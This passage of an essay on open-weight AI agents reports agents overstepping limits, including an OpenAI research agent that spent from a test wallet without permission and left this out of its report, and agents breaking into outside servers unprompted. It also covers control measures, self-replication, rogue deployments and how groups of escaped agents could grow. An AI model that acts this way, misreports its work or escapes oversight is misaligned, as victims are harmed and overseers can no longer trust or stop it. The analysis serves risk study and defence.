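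Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM 5.2, among other models, in its defence (Shen, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026; *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Open weights can therefore raise c as well as the number of attempts. This is some of the best evidence for the signatories' claim that defenders need strong open models, although few potential victims know as much about AI as Hugging Face does.

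OpenAI also paused parts of its testing infrastructure and added safeguards, which it could do because it was running the agents. If an anonymous holder had been running them, Hugging Face could still have closed the holes in its own systems, but the agents could have moved on to other organizations' systems.

A smaller incident took much longer to notice. On 26 June an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees to test an app on a practice version of a cryptocurrency network. It found a funded test wallet and spent from it without permission, then left the spending out of its final report. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, while auditing old runs. The tokens were worth almost nothing. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and set up alerts for its security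 staff.

OpenAI found the spending only because it had kept records and reviewed them. If the shop owner's agent did the same, she would have no reason to check, and the owner of a nearly worthless wallet might never complain. Attempts that cause little damage are the most useful warnings in Clymer and colleagues' formula, but they are the easiest to miss.

Finding an attempted attack doesn't always reveal who made it. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The research group Transluce reported the attempts to the government on 28 September. It considered them consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents.

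People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. In November 2026 several American organisations, including the aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase, had computer failures. IBTimes UK reports that the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A few such false alarms could make officials slower to act when AI is the cause.

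Most of the incidents in the Associated Press timeline became public because a company or an outside research group examined what the agents had done. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. In a control incident, a highly capable agent breaks the limits set by its task or by human oversight without being told to. Eurasia Review proposes that these organisations report near misses in a common format, so that others can compare and respond to them. For open-weight models, such a system would have to rely on reports from victims and from companies that host agents, because a holder who has stopped watching an agent has nothing to report.

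### Responses that don't need a recall

The simple formula assumes a complete recall, which open weights rule out. A partial response can still limit the risk substantially if it makes later attempts harder. Suppose again that s starts at 1 in 1,000 and people catch one attempt in ten. If the repairs after each caught attempt halve the success rate of all later attempts, the total risk is about 2%, compared with 1% for a complete recall. If the repairs cut the success rate by only a tenth each time, the total is about 9.5%.

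Much therefore depends on whether people make the repairs. The 25 hacking operations in Help Net Security's report targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September, and the attackers got into ten of them or took their data. They mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. The researchers concluded that AI had made attacks more numerous but not more sophisticated, so ordinary precautions still worked. But the ten victims evidently hadn't taken enough of them. Knowing how to stop an attack makes little difference to c until the next target uses that knowledge.

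The researchers think one person or a small team ran all 25 operations. An attacker's working hours used to limit how many targets he could pursue at once. Investigators face a similar limit, and AI may not lift it as fast as it does for attackers. If the number of minor attacks grows tenfold while the number of investigators stays the same, each attack gets less attention and c falls. More holders can raise the risk in this way even though N doesn't appear in s/(s + c).

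Withdrawing a dangerous tool failed to stop its use in October. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a free hacking scaffold whose developer took the code down because criminals were misusing it. Copies continued to circulate, including a commercial version. The security company CrowdStrike found that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, mainly with DeepSeek's models, and broke into nine. ARTEX is a scaffold, not a model, but public weights spread in the same way.

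In July, before these campaigns, Poireault (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that an attacker was using DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. The warning evidently didn't prevent the later campaigns. Some Chinese developers had begun to show restraint by the autumn, but this doesn't affect copies of older models.

None of the campaigns involved a full grant of autonomy. A human operator directed the ARTEX attacks, and a Google researcher, Rohit Nambiar, said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. His statement is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face unless he meant hacking by criminals and governments. Attackers can also use DeepSeek's models through a host, so some of them may not have been holders of the weights. The attackers were after data, so their success rate is useful evidence about data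 theft with AI but very weak evidence about s for a catastrophe.

Attackers also exploit open model servers of the kind that SentinelLABS counted. In Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the security company Symantec describes an agent that uses a stranger's model to plan and carry out attacks, with instructions to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The server's owner has not chosen to give the agent access or autonomy, and the attackers have no account for a provider to close. Symantec learned of the scheme because the attackers had sent their instructions to a decoy server. This kind of detection works whether the weights are public or private.

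Lawyers and engineers have proposed ways to restore something like a recall. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would require an agent to register each copy of itself before the copy first acts, so that revoking the original agent's credential would disable all of its copies. This could work well inside a company, but it depends on copies being made through software that enforces the rule, and by the paper's own account it will probably need further technical and legal layers. Someone who runs open weights with his own scaffold can leave that software out.

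Allen and colleagues propose controls in the payment networks that agents use. These include spending caps, like those banks can impose, and automatic breakers that cut off an agent's permissions when it spends abnormally fast. The limits exist only if whoever builds the payment service includes them, and a holder who dislikes them can look for another service.

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute. It finds that when agents from different owners meet on the open internet, control shifts from the organisation that deployed them towards shared infrastructure and collective action. For a careless holder's agent, c therefore depends mainly on banks, server companies and potential victims. They can keep c high without the holder's cooperation, but each sees only part of what the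 agent does.

If a model can survive on its own, the remaining options for stopping it are extreme. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that authorities might still stop the spread of a dangerous model's weights while only a limited group has them. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, preventing anyone from running the model could become effectively impossible. The paper cites a RAND study of last resorts against an AI that spreads by itself, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. These measures would themselves be catastrophes, so governments would probably use them too late or not at all.

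### Agents that keep themselves running

An agent that keeps running after its owner loses interest has more time to do harm, which raises h, and is harder to stop, which lowers c. Allen and colleagues, from the research consortium Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down. Somebody might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might become one by escaping its restrictions and copying itself.

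Simple autonomous agents have existed for some time. Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, runs agents that control their own wallets, raise money by issuing cryptocurrencies and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study of the system in which some agents survived market pressure and others died out. Some exploited quirks of the platform, and descendants came to behave differently from one another, which is a small piece of evidence against relying on agents with a common origin to keep the same dispositions. But these agents ran on infrastructure that people had built and maintained.

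Copying onto other people's infrastructure is harder. Allen and colleagues cite two sets of tests. In one, existing models made a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In the other, which AISI researchers ran, models completed many of the separate steps needed to spread to outside computers but couldn't complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Their review, which first appeared in June 2026, therefore judged that models couldn't replicate onto outside infrastructure.

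That conclusion may already be out of date. AISI's tests date from 2025, and in July 2026 agents broke into dozens of outside servers without being instructed to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also summarises the evaluation organisation's study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while people try to remove it. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so holders may soon have agents with similar abilities.

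### Groups of agents and the size at which they grow

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a group of agents that has started to spread by breaking into computers and setting up more agents there. In each round, an agent's attempt succeeds with some probability, and each success adds a certain number of new agents. The group also loses agents that run out of money, lose access or get caught. It grows only if the additions exceed the losses.

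Suppose each success adds two agents and the group loses 10% of its members per round. The group breaks even if each agent's chance of success per round is 10% divided by two, or 5%. At 4%, a group of 1,000 shrinks to about 360 after 50 rounds. At 6%, it grows to about 2,700. When agents work separately, the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks.

Group size matters if the agents cooperate, because a larger group can divide the work and share discoveries. Suppose the probability of success rises by one percentage point with every tenfold increase in size, from 4% for ten agents to 5% for 100 and 6% for 1,000. A group of 50 would then die out and a group of 200 would keep growing, even if the individual agents were equally capable. Ecologists see the same pattern in animals that survive better in large groups.

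The shop owner's single agent would start far below any such threshold and would probably disappear once she stopped paying for it. A company is much more likely to start above the threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Agents belonging to separate holders could reach the threshold together if they found each other and cooperated, and then the number of grants of full autonomy would matter again.

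Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion, not a forecast. It assumes that hostile agents never run out of computers to break into and that a large group of agents loses members at the same rate as a small one. Both assumptions favour growth. The second, for instance, ignores that 10,000 agents would attract far more attention than ten. Defenders can also raise the break-even point by removing agents faster, or lower the agents' success rate by fixing the weaknesses they use, and neither requires recalling the weights.

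Public weights help such a group even if no holder of open weights started it. An agent that escapes from a closed laboratory would have to steal its own weights to copy itself, and the laboratory guards those closely. The agent could instead download an open model and run it on the computers it had taken over. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled conditions, and repeating the tests for each new generation of models because better agents may be able to take off in smaller groups. A developer can do this before it publishes a model, but afterwards it cannot control how many agents run at once.
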